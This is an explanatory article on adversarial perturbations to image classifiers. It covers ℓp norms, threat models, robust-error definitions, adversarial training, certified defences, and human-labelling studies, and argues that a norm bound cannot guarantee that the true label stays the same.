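# Adversarial perturbations and the true label: when an attack changes what the correct answer is

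## What is an adversarial perturbation, and what does "imperceptible" mean?

An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Most research on these changes concerns image classifiers, which take an image and return one label from a fixed list. The image is represented as a list of numbers, one for the strength of each colour at each pixel, usually scaled from 0 to 1. The model uses these numbers to compute a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score.

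The best-known early demonstration is in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). The researchers took photographs that the image network AlexNet classified correctly and searched for a very small change to each that would make the network label it an ostrich. The altered photographs looked like the originals, but AlexNet labelled every one shown in the paper an ostrich. In tests on handwritten digits, some of the altered images also fooled networks trained separately on different data, so the fault was not specific to one training run. The researchers called the altered inputs "adversarial examples". The perturbation is the difference between the altered input and the original.

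Replacing a photograph of a bus with one of an ostrich would also make the network answer "ostrich", but that answer would be correct. The definition therefore needs a condition that keeps the picture a picture of the same thing. Most researchers have limited the size of the change and assumed that the correct answer stays the same within that limit. But a change within the limit can sometimes turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another, and then a model that keeps its old answer is wrong.

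### Norms and budgets

A norm reduces a whole list of changes to a single number, the size of the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three in common use:

- ℓ0 counts the pixels that changed, however much each one changed.
- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance. Square every change, add up the squares and take the square root.
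- ℓ∞ is the largest single change. Any number of values may move, but none by more than this.

The budget, written ε, is the largest size the attacker may use under the chosen norm.

An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest possible step is 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. A common budget is ℓ∞ = 8/255, about 0.031. If an attacker changes every value by the full 8/255, the perturbation's ℓ∞ size is 8/255, its ℓ0 size is 1,024 (every pixel), and its ℓ2 size is √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74.

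If one black pixel in the same picture is turned white instead, the change has an ℓ0 size of 1, an ℓ2 size of √3 (about 1.73), and an ℓ∞ size of 1, which is the maximum. The white dot and the faint haze over the whole picture are therefore almost the same size in ℓ2, but the dot is about 32 times larger in ℓ∞ and the haze is 1,024 times larger in ℓ0. Because the size of a perturbation depends so much on the norm, a value of ε is meaningful only when the norm is specified.

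### Threat models and robust error

The budget is one part of a threat model, which states what kind of attacker a defence is meant to withstand. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. Knowledge ranges from full access to the model's internals ("white-box") to seeing only its outputs. Capabilities cover what the attacker may alter, and the norm budget limits these. Without limits, an attacker could corrupt the model's weights, or repaint the picture until it showed something else. A stated threat model also makes a claim of robustness testable. If a defence is claimed to withstand perturbations up to an ℓ2 size of 1.5, only an attack within that size refutes the claim.

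The usual measure of success against such an attacker is robust error. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define it in a way that amounts to this probability:

$$\text{robust error} = \Pr\big[\, f(x+\Delta)\neq y \ \text{ for at least one } \Delta \text{ of size } \|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon \,\big]$$

Here f is the classifier, x an input drawn at random from the data, y its label and Δ the perturbation. An input scores 1 if any perturbation within the budget makes the model's answer differ from y, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the robust error. One minus the robust error is the nominal robust accuracy, the share of inputs for which the model gives the original label under every perturbation within the budget.

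Nobody can try every change, so researchers run the strongest attack they have and count the pictures the model still classifies correctly. A weak attack leaves too many of these and makes the model look more robust than it is. A separate problem is that, even with a perfect attack, the formula compares the model's answer with y, the label the picture had before the attack, regardless of what a person would call x + Δ. This is why "nominal" is the right word for the accuracy.

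Progress has been slow even on this narrow measure. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) count changes of at most 8/255 per pixel among the simple threat models of the field's early years, and they judge robustness to norm-bounded changes "largely unsolved".

### Adversarial training and certification

Adversarial training is the main practical defence: attack the model while it is learning, and teach it the original label for each attacked input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set it out as a contest between two optimisers:

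$$\min_{\theta}\ \text{average over all } (x,y) \text{ of } \Big(\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon} \text{loss}_{\theta}(x+\Delta;\, y)\Big)$$

The loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, θ stands for the model's adjustable weights, and Δ again ranges over the permitted perturbations. The attacker seeks the inner maximum, which Mądry and colleagues approximate with projected gradient descent. This method takes many small steps in the direction that raises the loss and brings the image back within the budget after each one. For the outer minimum, the trainer adjusts the weights so that even the attacked images get the label y. Their best models of 2017 kept the original label on more than 89% of attacked images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on 46% of attacked images from CIFAR-10.

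The label y is again the original one. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) wrote that an early form of the method replaces the human labeller with a heuristic one that "copies labels from nearby points". If the attack has changed what the picture shows, the copied label is wrong and the model learns a mistake.

A certified defence replaces the search for attacks with a proof. For a given input, the certificate guarantees that the model's answer is the same everywhere within a stated distance, so no attack inside that distance can move it, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. One method that scales to large networks is randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to the input many times over, classify each noisy copy and return the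 most frequent answer. If that answer has probability $p_A$, the runner-up has probability $p_B$ and the noise has standard deviation σ, then the answer cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, the radius comes to about 0.64. (Since the probabilities come from sampling, the guarantee holds with very high probability and not with certainty.) On ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct answer for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, and for 12% at a radius of 3.

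The proof shows that the model's answer stays the same within a certain distance of the input. That answer is correct throughout only if the true label also stays the same, which the proof doesn't establish.

### What the norm was standing in for

From the start, researchers used the norm bound as a stand-in for unchanged meaning. Szegedy and colleagues minimised the ℓ2 size of the change, reasoning in their introduction that a small perturbation "cannot change the object category of an image". A few pages later, they make the weaker claim that imperceptibly tiny perturbations "do not normally change the underlying class".

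Goodfellow and colleagues offered a tighter argument for ℓ∞. An image file with 8 bits per value discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should not react to changes too small for the file to record. Their photographic example, with ε = 0.007, fits this reasoning because 0.007 is about the size of the smallest bit on the number scale of the network they attacked. But for MNIST they used ε = 0.25, about 64 times the smallest step, so they needed a different justification. They pointed out that MNIST pixels are in effect either ink or no ink, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. This second justification is a claim about what people see, so it needs evidence from people. The argument from file precision also doesn't cover the now-common budget of 8/255, which is eight recordable steps.

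Later work mostly acknowledged that it was using a norm as a stand-in for human perception. Carlini and Wagner wrote that no distance metric is a perfect measure of human similarity. Mądry and colleagues meant their permitted set to capture perceptual similarity, and left better notions of it to future research. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) explains that researchers use a norm because what people can perceive is hard to measure. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still defines adversarial perturbations as "imperceptible changes to the input" and lists ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ0 as the usual bounds.

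Carlini and colleagues defend testing with norm-bounded attacks. They concede that these attacks match real threats poorly, but argue that a model that fails against them will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. Rando and colleagues likewise call robustness inside the norm ball (the set of all inputs within the budget) a necessary but not sufficient condition. This seems right as long as no perturbation in the ball changes the correct label. If some do, a good model should change its answer on those inputs, so robustness no longer requires the same answer across the whole ball, and giving it would be a mistake.

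### Seeing the change and changing the label

The word "imperceptible" conflates two questions, whether a person can see the change and whether the correct label changes. The answer to one does not determine the answer to the other, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Correct label stays the same | Correct label changes |
|---|---|---|
| **People do not notice the change** | Faint pixel noise | Nearly empty |
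| **People notice the change** | A sticker on a stop sign | A 3 redrawn as a 5 |

The textbook adversarial perturbation is faint pixel noise. In an extreme example, Carlini and Wagner made an ImageNet classifier fail by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which no eye can detect. Most perturbations described as invisible have less margin than this, and whether they are noticed depends on who is looking and at what. For *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six US election-security experts examined physical examples of attacked images and decided by majority vote which noise levels counted as imperceptible. They chose 16/255 for ℓ∞, twice the common budget, and 2 for ℓ2. Another panel, or people viewing the same images enlarged on a good screen, could well choose different levels, so a claim of imperceptibility should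 state the viewing conditions.

A stop sign with clearly visible stickers on it is still a stop sign, so a classifier that labels it as anything else is wrong. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) computed a pattern of black and white patches, stuck it on a real stop sign and photographed the sign from a range of distances and angles. Their classifier read it as a Speed Limit 45 sign in 100% of the laboratory images and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. Because a camera may not register a very faint pattern, they made the patches visible and shaped them to resemble graffiti, which drivers often see and ignore. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) reports that a single black or white sticker in the right place can cause a misclassification, in tests on Street View images of real signs.

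Redrawing a 3 as a 5 is also easy to see, but it changes the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues show an MNIST digit whose correct label changes when only 20 of its 784 pixels are altered. Nominal robust accuracy still uses the original label, so when a 3 has been redrawn as a 5, it counts the wrong answer, 3, as a success and the right answer, 5, as a failure.

A change can also go unseen and still alter the correct label. This hardly ever happens when a person decides the label by looking, because people normally give the same name to two pictures that look the same to them. It can happen when the label depends on something other than appearance. A program is malware because of what it does when it runs. Carlini and colleagues note that an attacker modifying malware has to preserve the malicious behaviour but need not keep the change small. Altering one byte among several million could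 disable such a program. Nobody paging through the file would spot the difference, but the correct label would change from malicious to harmless.

Someone could redraw a picture of a 3 as a 5 in a thousand steps, each too slight to notice. If a panel's majority vote sets the official label, that vote must change at some step, even though nobody comparing the pictures before and after it would see a difference. At that step, the label depends on how many votes each option gets and the rule for counting them.

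## Who decides the true label once an input has been altered?

The true label of an altered picture is the one people would give it after the change. Researchers formalise this with a labelling oracle, a function O that returns the correct label for any input, including inputs that no camera would produce. Tramèr and colleagues add a "garbage class", written ⊥, to the oracle's outputs for inputs with no valid label. If an attacker smears a handwritten 3 until nobody can read it, the oracle returns ⊥.

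A perturbation can remove an input's label without giving it a new one, as when a "3" is smeared until it no longer shows any digit. Tramèr and colleagues require a classifier to agree with the oracle only on inputs that have a label, so a model may give any answer on the smeared image. The usual formula for robust error has no such exception, so it counts a model as wrong if it stops answering "3", even though "3" is no longer correct either.

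The natural test is to compare the model's answer with the oracle's, but Tramèr and colleagues note that this has proved hard to do because nobody has the oracle as software. Most researchers instead compare the model's answer with something easier to obtain, and their choices differ.

### Three definitions of adversarial risk

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions by what they set against f(x′), the model's answer on the altered input x′:

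- **Prediction change:** the attack succeeds if f(x′) ≠ f(x), meaning that the model no longer gives the answer it gave before.
- **Corrupted instance:** the attack succeeds if f(x′) ≠ O(x), meaning that the model does not give the original label. This is the comparison behind robust error and nominal robust accuracy.
- **Error region:** the attack succeeds if f(x′) ≠ O(x′), meaning that the model is wrong about the input it now has in front of it.

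In each case the risk is the probability that a random input has at least one x′ within the budget for which the attack succeeds. (Learning theorists often say "constant-in-the-ball" for corrupted instance and "exact-in-the-ball" for error region, as in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022).)

If no perturbation within the budget changes the true label, corrupted-instance risk and error-region risk are equal. If the model is also right about every unaltered input, all three risks are equal. Diochnos and colleagues accept that both conditions hold in some natural settings, such as when the original and altered pictures look alike to people, but not in general.

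### A one-dimensional example

Suppose an input is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Its true label is "high" if it is at least 0.5 and "low" otherwise, and the attacker may move the number by up to 0.1 in either direction. Here are the risks for a perfect classifier, two classifiers that set the boundary too high, and one that always answers "high".

| | Boundary at 0.5 (perfect) | Boundary at 0.52 | Boundary at 0.6 | Always "high" |
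|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prediction change** | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| **Corrupted instance** | 20% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| **Error region** | 0% | 22% | 30% | 60% |

The attacker can push any number between 0.4 and 0.6 across the true boundary. The perfect classifier then correctly changes its answer, which is a failure under both the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. Its error-region risk is zero because it never gives a wrong answer.

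The classifier with its boundary at 0.52 is wrong between 0.50 and 0.52. The attacker can push any input from 0.40 to 0.62 into that strip, so 22% of inputs are vulnerable under the error region definition. Under the other two definitions, the vulnerable inputs run from 0.42 to 0.62, or 20%. The input 0.45 is vulnerable under all three. Under prediction change and corrupted instance, this is because the attacker can move it to 0.55, where the model correctly answers "high". Under error region, it is because the attacker can move it to 0.51, where the model still answers "low" and is wrong. The mistake at 0.51 is an invariance error, meaning that the true label changes but the model's answer doesn't. A sensitivity error is a changed answer when the true label has stayed the same.

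The prediction-change definition measures only whether a classifier's answer stays the same, so a classifier that ignores its input gets the best score. The corrupted-instance definition gives some weight to accuracy, but in this example it gives the same score to the perfect classifier and to one that gets a tenth of all unaltered numbers wrong. The perfect classifier's corrupted-instance risk is twice the budget, so once the attacker can move a number by more than 0.25, a classifier that always answers "high" scores better than the perfect one.

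This also happens in higher dimensions. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), a thesis, gives the example of parity, where the label of a string of bits depends on whether a chosen group of them contains an odd number of 1s. Flipping one bit in the group always changes the true label. If an attacker can flip one bit, the correct classifier therefore has a corrupted-instance risk of 100%, while a classifier that always gives the same answer has a risk of 50%.

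Error-region risk depends only on whether the model agrees with the oracle, which seems to me the right target. But it is awkwardly sensitive to small errors. Moving the model's boundary from 0.5 to 0.501 raises the risk from zero to 20.1%, because many inputs can be perturbed into even a tiny region of error. We can't tell which figure applies unless we know the true boundary to within a thousandth.

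Scoring against the original label can also make a model look more robust than it is. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that output "yes" only if every feature on a list is present, applied to random strings of features. Suppose the true list has 10 features and the learned list has those 10 plus 90 more. One standard algorithm, FIND-S, often learns lists that are much too long. By their formula, an attacker needs about 50 changes on average to alter the learned rule's output, but 11 changes are always enough to make that output wrong. The attacker can switch on the 10 features on the true list, which makes the correct answer "yes", while the learned rule almost always still outputs "no".

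### Standing in for the oracle

Computing corrupted-instance risk requires only the model and the labels that came with the data. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* that error-region risk also requires the true labels of inputs outside the data set. They still prefer the error-region definition for theoretical work, where they can assume access to an oracle that supplies those labels. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) describes error-region risk as typically not measurable because those labels are unavailable, and uses the original labels instead.

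With images, people can at least be asked for the true label. But no panel could label every altered version within the perturbation budget, since a CIFAR-10 image has up to about 10^3,780 of them at ℓ∞ = 8/255. In practice, raters see only the images that an attack returns. If they see only the successful attacks, they can discard those whose true label changed, but they will not find the invariance errors, because a standard attack discards any image on which the model keeps its answer.

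The best-documented human panel for CIFAR-10 judged unattacked images. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected CIFAR-10H, a data set of 511,400 judgements on the 10,000 test images, about 51 per image. Each of the 2,571 participants sorted 200 images by clicking one of ten labels, which appeared in shuffled positions. Participants were asked to be quick and accurate but had no time limit. The researchers checked attention with an obvious image every 20 trials and dropped the 14 people who scored below 75% on these images.

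Several choices in such a design affect what the "true label" turns out to be.

According to Peterson and colleagues, researchers usually take the most frequent human answer as the true label or let the data set's creators decide. Tramèr and colleagues count a digit's label as changed only if more than 70% of raters agree on a new one. Suppose that 60% of raters call an altered 3 a 5 and the rest still call it a 3. The true label is now 5 if the most frequent answer decides it, but it is still 3 under the 70% rule. The stricter rule suits a researcher who wants to be sure of each label change, but it counts ambiguous pictures as unchanged.

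CIFAR-10H has no "cannot tell" option, so a person looking at an unrecognisable image has to pick one of ten classes. The garbage class then appears only indirectly, as votes scattered across the classes. For altered text, *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) let annotators leave the answer blank if they thought a question had become unanswerable. Two people judged each item, a third also judged it if they disagreed, and the majority decision was used.

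In *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025), five annotators saw two images and voted on whether both showed the "same item". Extra or missing accessories did not matter as long as the overall item was the same. Asking whether two images show the same item is different from asking what the second one shows. If a photograph of one dog were altered to show another, the class would still be "dog", but the item would have changed. A person who has just seen the original may also think they see it in an altered image that would otherwise puzzle them.

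Diochnos and colleagues mention attacks meant to fool people who have limited time to look, with images so confusing that "I do not know" would be a plausible reply. The same person might label such an image correctly after a longer look, so a true label needs a stated viewing time, and it may also need a particular kind of viewer. Peterson and colleagues relied on crowd workers, which is reasonable for frogs and trucks, but a crowd's majority vote on a medical scan would carry little weight. They note that studies of medical diagnosis have collected the varying judgements of experts.

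### When people disagree before any attack

Some inputs have no settled label for a perturbation to preserve. The problem is small on CIFAR-10, where the most frequent human vote in CIFAR-10H differs from the official label for 0.8% of the test images (Guo, 2026, *Hard or Mislabeled?*).

A vote can be close without going against the official label. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, measure this with a score for each image:

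$$\text{label uncertainty} = 1 - (\text{share of votes for the official label}) + (\text{largest share for any other label})$$

The score is 0 if everyone agrees with the official label, 1 if another label is equally popular, and 2 if everyone agrees on a different one. An image officially labeled "cat" that 60% of people call a cat and 30% call a dog scores 0.7. More than 80% of CIFAR-10 test images score below 0.1, and around 2% score above 0.7.

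Models tend to fail on the disputed images. Zhang and Evans found that the images leading adversarially trained classifiers got wrong had an average score between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set. They used this finding to revise an estimate of how robust any classifier could be. If a model is wrong about 8% of inputs, every input within the budget of one of those mistakes is also vulnerable, just as the narrow strip in the one-dimensional example exposed 22% of the numbers. Arranging the mistakes as favourably as possible gives an upper limit on robustness of about 90% at ℓ∞ = 8/255. Requiring the mistakes to fall on images as disputed as those that real models miss lowers the limit to about 82%. The best model in their comparison reached 66%, so most of its shortfall from the 90% limit remained unexplained.

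Their experiment with abstention supports the same conclusion. When they let one robust classifier skip the 2% of images with scores above 0.7, its nominal robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. That is close to the largest gain possible from skipping 2%, but the classifier still failed under attack on nearly 40% of the remaining images. Disagreement over the original images is therefore a minor cause of failure on CIFAR-10. The votes can't be used to measure how often an attack creates new disagreement, because the CIFAR-10H annotators never saw attacked images.

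The true label is less clear in ImageNet, where it depends on the labelling procedure even for unaltered photographs. Guo compares two human relabellings of its 50,000 validation images. For ReImageNet, annotators drew a box around every noticeable object and named it. For ReaL, raters accepted or rejected classes that a set of models had proposed. The original label is wrong for 11.1% of images by ReImageNet and 15.7% by ReaL, and the two agree on whether it is right for only 86%. Of the images that all 66 conventionally trained classifiers in Guo's study appear to get wrong, 61% have a wrong original label by ReImageNet. A classifier that named only what ReImageNet's annotators found would be marked wrong on about a ninth of the validation images before any attack.

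A further 30% of ImageNet's validation images show several labelled objects. For example, a photograph of a desk with a keyboard on it might be officially labelled "desk". If an attack changes the model's answer from "desk" to "keyboard", prediction change and corrupted instance both count this as a success for the attacker, even though "keyboard" is also correct. For such images, the oracle has to return a set of acceptable labels, and the model is wrong only if its answer falls outside that set. A change of answer within the set after a tiny perturbation may still raise concerns about the model's stability, but it isn't evidence that the model misclassified the picture.

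### The case for keeping the original label

Most researchers keep the original label, partly because it costs nothing. Peterson and colleagues paid participants $1.50 each, or just under $3,900 in all, to label one set of 10,000 images. Each pairing of a model with an attack produces a new set of altered images, so labelling the results of one attack on 50 models at the same rate would cost over $190,000. Keeping the original label also makes scores reproducible. Two laboratories that run the same attack on the same model score it identically, whereas two panels of raters might not, and a researcher can't improve a result by recruiting more lenient raters. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, still describe this way of defining adversarial examples as widely accepted, but note that it becomes ambiguous when the model is wrong about the original input and right about a neighbour.

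Diochnos and colleagues suggest keeping the definition of risk separate from the method of estimating it. The original label then serves as an approximation of the true one, and its error can be bounded. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) states the usual implicit assumption as a condition that perturbations preserve labels up to some tolerance, and observes that the literature in effect sets this tolerance to zero. If some perturbations do change the label, corrupted-instance risk and error-region risk can differ by at most the share of inputs that have a label-changing perturbation within the budget, because the two comparisons are the same for every other input. If that share is 1%, using the original label is harmless for most purposes. In the one-dimensional example the share is 20%, and the perfect classifier's score is off by the full 20 points.

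The convention fails when the classes lie close together relative to the perturbation budget. The 2023 thesis contrasts CIFAR-10, where boats and dogs are far apart, with MNIST, where a few strokes turn several digits into an 8 and one sample image could be a 1 or a 7. The convention also fails when the original label was wrong, and changing the budget can't fix that.

A smaller budget would avoid the trouble near a boundary but give up protection elsewhere. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) describes this trade-off and proposes robustness regions that vary from point to point. In the example, a classifier would have to keep its answer constant only within 0.05 of the input 0.45, but could reasonably do so within 0.4 of the input 0.9. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) similarly requires a constant answer around an input only as far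 as the best possible predictor's answer is constant, so the perfect classifier gets a perfect score. This requires knowing where the best predictor changes its answer, which a sample of data doesn't directly show, so the paper proposes a substitute that can be computed from the sample.

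## Why can a norm bound not separate noise from a change of meaning?

Scoring a model against the original label is harmless only if every perturbation within the budget preserves the true label. A norm can't ensure this, because it measures how much the pixel values change, not where they change. Suppose we subtract an image of a 3 from an image of a 5, shuffle the resulting differences among the pixels and flip some of their signs. The ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms stay the same. But adding the original differences to the 3 turns it into the 5, while adding the shuffled ones leaves a 3 with scattered specks.

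### Small perturbations that change the label

Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 19. They also added random noise of the same size to the original photograph, and describe this noise as imperceptible. A classifier that keeps its answer for all perturbations up to that size must call the pineapple a goldfinch.

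On a 224 × 224 pixel image, an ℓ2 budget of 19 lets an attacker change every value by about 12/255. The same budget allows a change of 0.3 to every value in a 36 × 36 pixel patch. That patch covers less than 3% of the image, but it may contain a whole bird. Tramèr and colleagues expect this problem in any collection of images with small objects, because an attacker can cover a small object with a small ℓ2 change.

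In a very simple image, changing one pixel can change the correct label. Kumar (2018), in *A general metric for identifying adversarial images*, shows a 6 that becomes a 5 when a single pixel changes, a difference of less than 1% in ℓ2. Kumar leaves readers to judge this illustration and did not test it on a panel.

In ℓ2, the difference between two handwritten digits with different labels can also be smaller than noise that leaves a digit readable. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) compared MNIST digits from different classes, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. One of the closest pairs was a 7 and a 9, only 3.21 apart in ℓ2. Adding or subtracting 0.25 at every pixel is a change of size 7 in ℓ2, yet people can still read the digit. The ℓ∞ norm correctly ranks the noise as the smaller change, at 0.25 against 0.996 for the pair. Goodfellow concluded that some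 norms are better than others for extending a label to nearby images, but noted that ℓ0 can do better in other examples.

The evidence against ℓ∞ on photographs is less clear. Co, de Maupeou and colleagues (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, added patterns that computer-graphics artists use to draw natural textures, changing no pixel value by more than 16/255. In their example, a classifier gave the original photograph of a tabby cat a 71% probability of being a tabby. After the pattern was added, it ranked "shower curtain" first, at 24%, and "tabby" second, at 16%. Co and colleagues count this as the model's mistake, and describe the norm bound as a proxy for an unchanged true label. Tramèr and colleagues think the cat has taken on the look of a shower-curtain print, which would make "shower curtain" a defensible answer.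 Neither group reports asking people what the picture showed. This example is weaker than the pineapple because the cat is still in the picture.

### Large perturbations that preserve it

A perturbation can also have a large norm without changing the meaning. For example, an image might show a white vertical stroke on a black background, one pixel wide and 20 pixels long. Moving the stroke one pixel to the right turns 20 white pixels black and 20 black pixels white. The change has the largest possible ℓ∞ size, 1, and an ℓ2 size of √40, or about 6.3. That is almost twice the ℓ2 distance between Goodfellow's 7 and 9, although nobody would read the stroke differently. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) argues that an ideal metric would stay close to zero for small shifts like this.

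Photographs behave the same way, because a shift changes the values wherever there is an edge. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured two CIFAR-10 pictures, one of a dog and one of a horse, after slight shifts and rotations. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed in each picture. The perturbations measured at least 15.83 in ℓ2 and 0.87 in ℓ∞, compared with a common ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) makes this kind of comparison across the whole CIFAR-10 test set and finds that none of the scaled, rotated and shifted pictures falls within the usual norm budgets.

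*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) treats small rotations and shifts as a separate kind of attack. The attacker searches over a rotation angle and two shift distances instead of pixel values. Testing a defence only inside a norm ball does not show that it resists such an attack.

Lighting has a similar effect. Raising every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.1 makes it a little brighter, but the perturbation has an ℓ∞ size of 0.1, more than three times the common budget, and an ℓ2 size of about 5.5. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a norm treats all pixels alike, although some, such as those that form edges, matter more than others.

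### Three studies with human participants

Sharif and colleagues describe the two failures in terms of whether a small norm is necessary, and whether it is sufficient, for two images to look alike. The shifted pictures show that it is not necessary. To test whether it is sufficient, they ran three online studies, one for each norm, with 399 participants in the United States.

Each participant saw 25 images and chose one of ten labels for each. One group saw unaltered images. A second group saw versions altered to mislead a neural network but look unchanged to people. A third saw versions altered by about the same norm to mislead both people and the network. Nobody saw more than one version of an image, so participants couldn't use the original to interpret the altered one.

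For the ℓ0 study, a team member edited 75 handwritten digits by hand, changing as few pixels as possible. For the other two studies, the researchers used an algorithm on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures to find images within the norm budget that fooled the network and scored low on structural similarity (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two images look.

| | ℓ0, digits | ℓ2, photographs | ℓ∞, photographs |
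|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 201 | 99 | 99 |
| **Size of the perturbation** | 4–5% of pixels on average | 6 | 0.1 |
| **Accuracy on unaltered images** | 95% | 93% | 91% |
| **Accuracy on images meant to fool only the network** | 97% | 89% | 79% |
| **Accuracy on images meant to fool people too** | 3% | 57% | 36% |
| **Confidence on images meant to fool people too (1 to 5)** | 4.19 | 2.97 | 3.04 |

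The ℓ0 result is the clearest. People almost never gave the original digit, and they were nearly as confident as the people who saw unaltered digits, whose confidence averaged 4.47. The edits had turned one digit into another. On the photographs, confidence fell along with accuracy. Many of those pictures may have become hard to recognise without looking like something else. Participants had to choose one of the ten labels, so the accuracy figures don't show whether a picture had gained a new label or only lost its original one.

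The budgets for the photographs were also large. An ℓ∞ size of 0.1 is about 25/255, three times the common budget, and an ℓ2 size of 6 is more than three times the largest that 8/255 allows. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller budgets might make it impossible to fool people, although attacks on the network might then fail too. The brighter picture described above would fit within both budgets. Changes of the same norm size can therefore make a picture slightly brighter or leave only about a third to a half of viewers able to name it.

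### Aligned and random perturbations

These differences arise because many small changes can either add up or cancel. Take a linear detector that gives each of an image's d values a weight of +1 or −1, adds up the weighted values, and reports a pattern if the total is high. An attacker limited to an ℓ∞ norm of ε can raise every value with a positive weight and lower every value with a negative weight by ε. Each change adds ε to the total, so the total rises by ε × d. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically moves by about ε × √d.

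For a CIFAR-10 image with a budget of 8/255, the two results are:

$$\text{aligned: } 3{,}072\times\tfrac{8}{255}\approx 96 \qquad\qquad \text{random: } \sqrt{3{,}072}\times\tfrac{8}{255}\approx 1.7$$

The aligned perturbation moves the detector 55 times as far, yet the two perturbations have the same size in ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

Goodfellow and colleagues used this calculation to explain why neural networks, which behave largely linearly, fail under tiny perturbations. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that linear classifiers withstand random noise larger than worst-case noise by a factor proportional to √d. They also trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 4s from 5s, with every image scaled to an ℓ2 length of 1. On average, a worst-case perturbation of size 0.08 changed its answer, but random noise had to reach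 0.97 to change it more than 1% of the time. The average distance from an image to the nearest example of the other digit was 0.72, so random noise could be larger than the typical distance between a 4 and the nearest 5 and still rarely change the answer.

The detector's pattern may be meaningless to people, in which case a perturbation aligned with it fools the model without changing the true label. But people may also use the pattern to tell the classes apart, and then the perturbation pushes the picture towards a different true label.

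Fawzi and colleagues show both possibilities with four-pixel images of either a vertical or a horizontal line. The images with vertical lines are also very slightly brighter. A linear classifier can sort the images perfectly by brightness, but a barely visible ℓ2 change of 0.1 flips its answer. A classifier that responds to the line's direction changes its answer only after a perturbation of about 0.71, which visibly alters the line. An ℓ2 budget of 0.8 allows both perturbations, but only the second changes what the picture shows.

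This also makes random noise a poor test of whether a budget preserves labels, because it almost never lines up with a particular pattern. To move the detector even half as far as the aligned perturbation does, the noise would need an effect about 28 standard deviations from its average. So even if people recognise every picture with random noise at 8/255, another perturbation within that budget may still change the label.

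Co and colleagues tested 10,000 random-sign perturbations at 16/255 on one ImageNet classifier, adding each to thousands of images. The error rate varied little between perturbations, from 26.0% to 27.9%, compared with 22.3% on unaltered images. For 1,000 patterns of one texture type under the same norm bound, it ranged from 26.4% to 73.2%. These rates count predictions that differ from the original label, so they measure the effect on the model, not on people. But Co and colleagues also note that coarse patterns appear more visible than fine ones at the same norm, so a pattern's arrangement matters to human viewers as well.

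### The smallest label-changing distance

How large a budget an image can bear depends on how close it is to an image with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues define this distance as

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\big\{\, \|\Delta\| \;:\; O(x+\Delta)\notin\{y,\bot\} \,\big\}$$

where O is the labelling oracle, y is the original label and ⊥ is the garbage class. An unreadable smear doesn't count, because the altered image has to have a new label. In the one-dimensional example, ε*(x) is the distance from x to the true boundary at 0.5.

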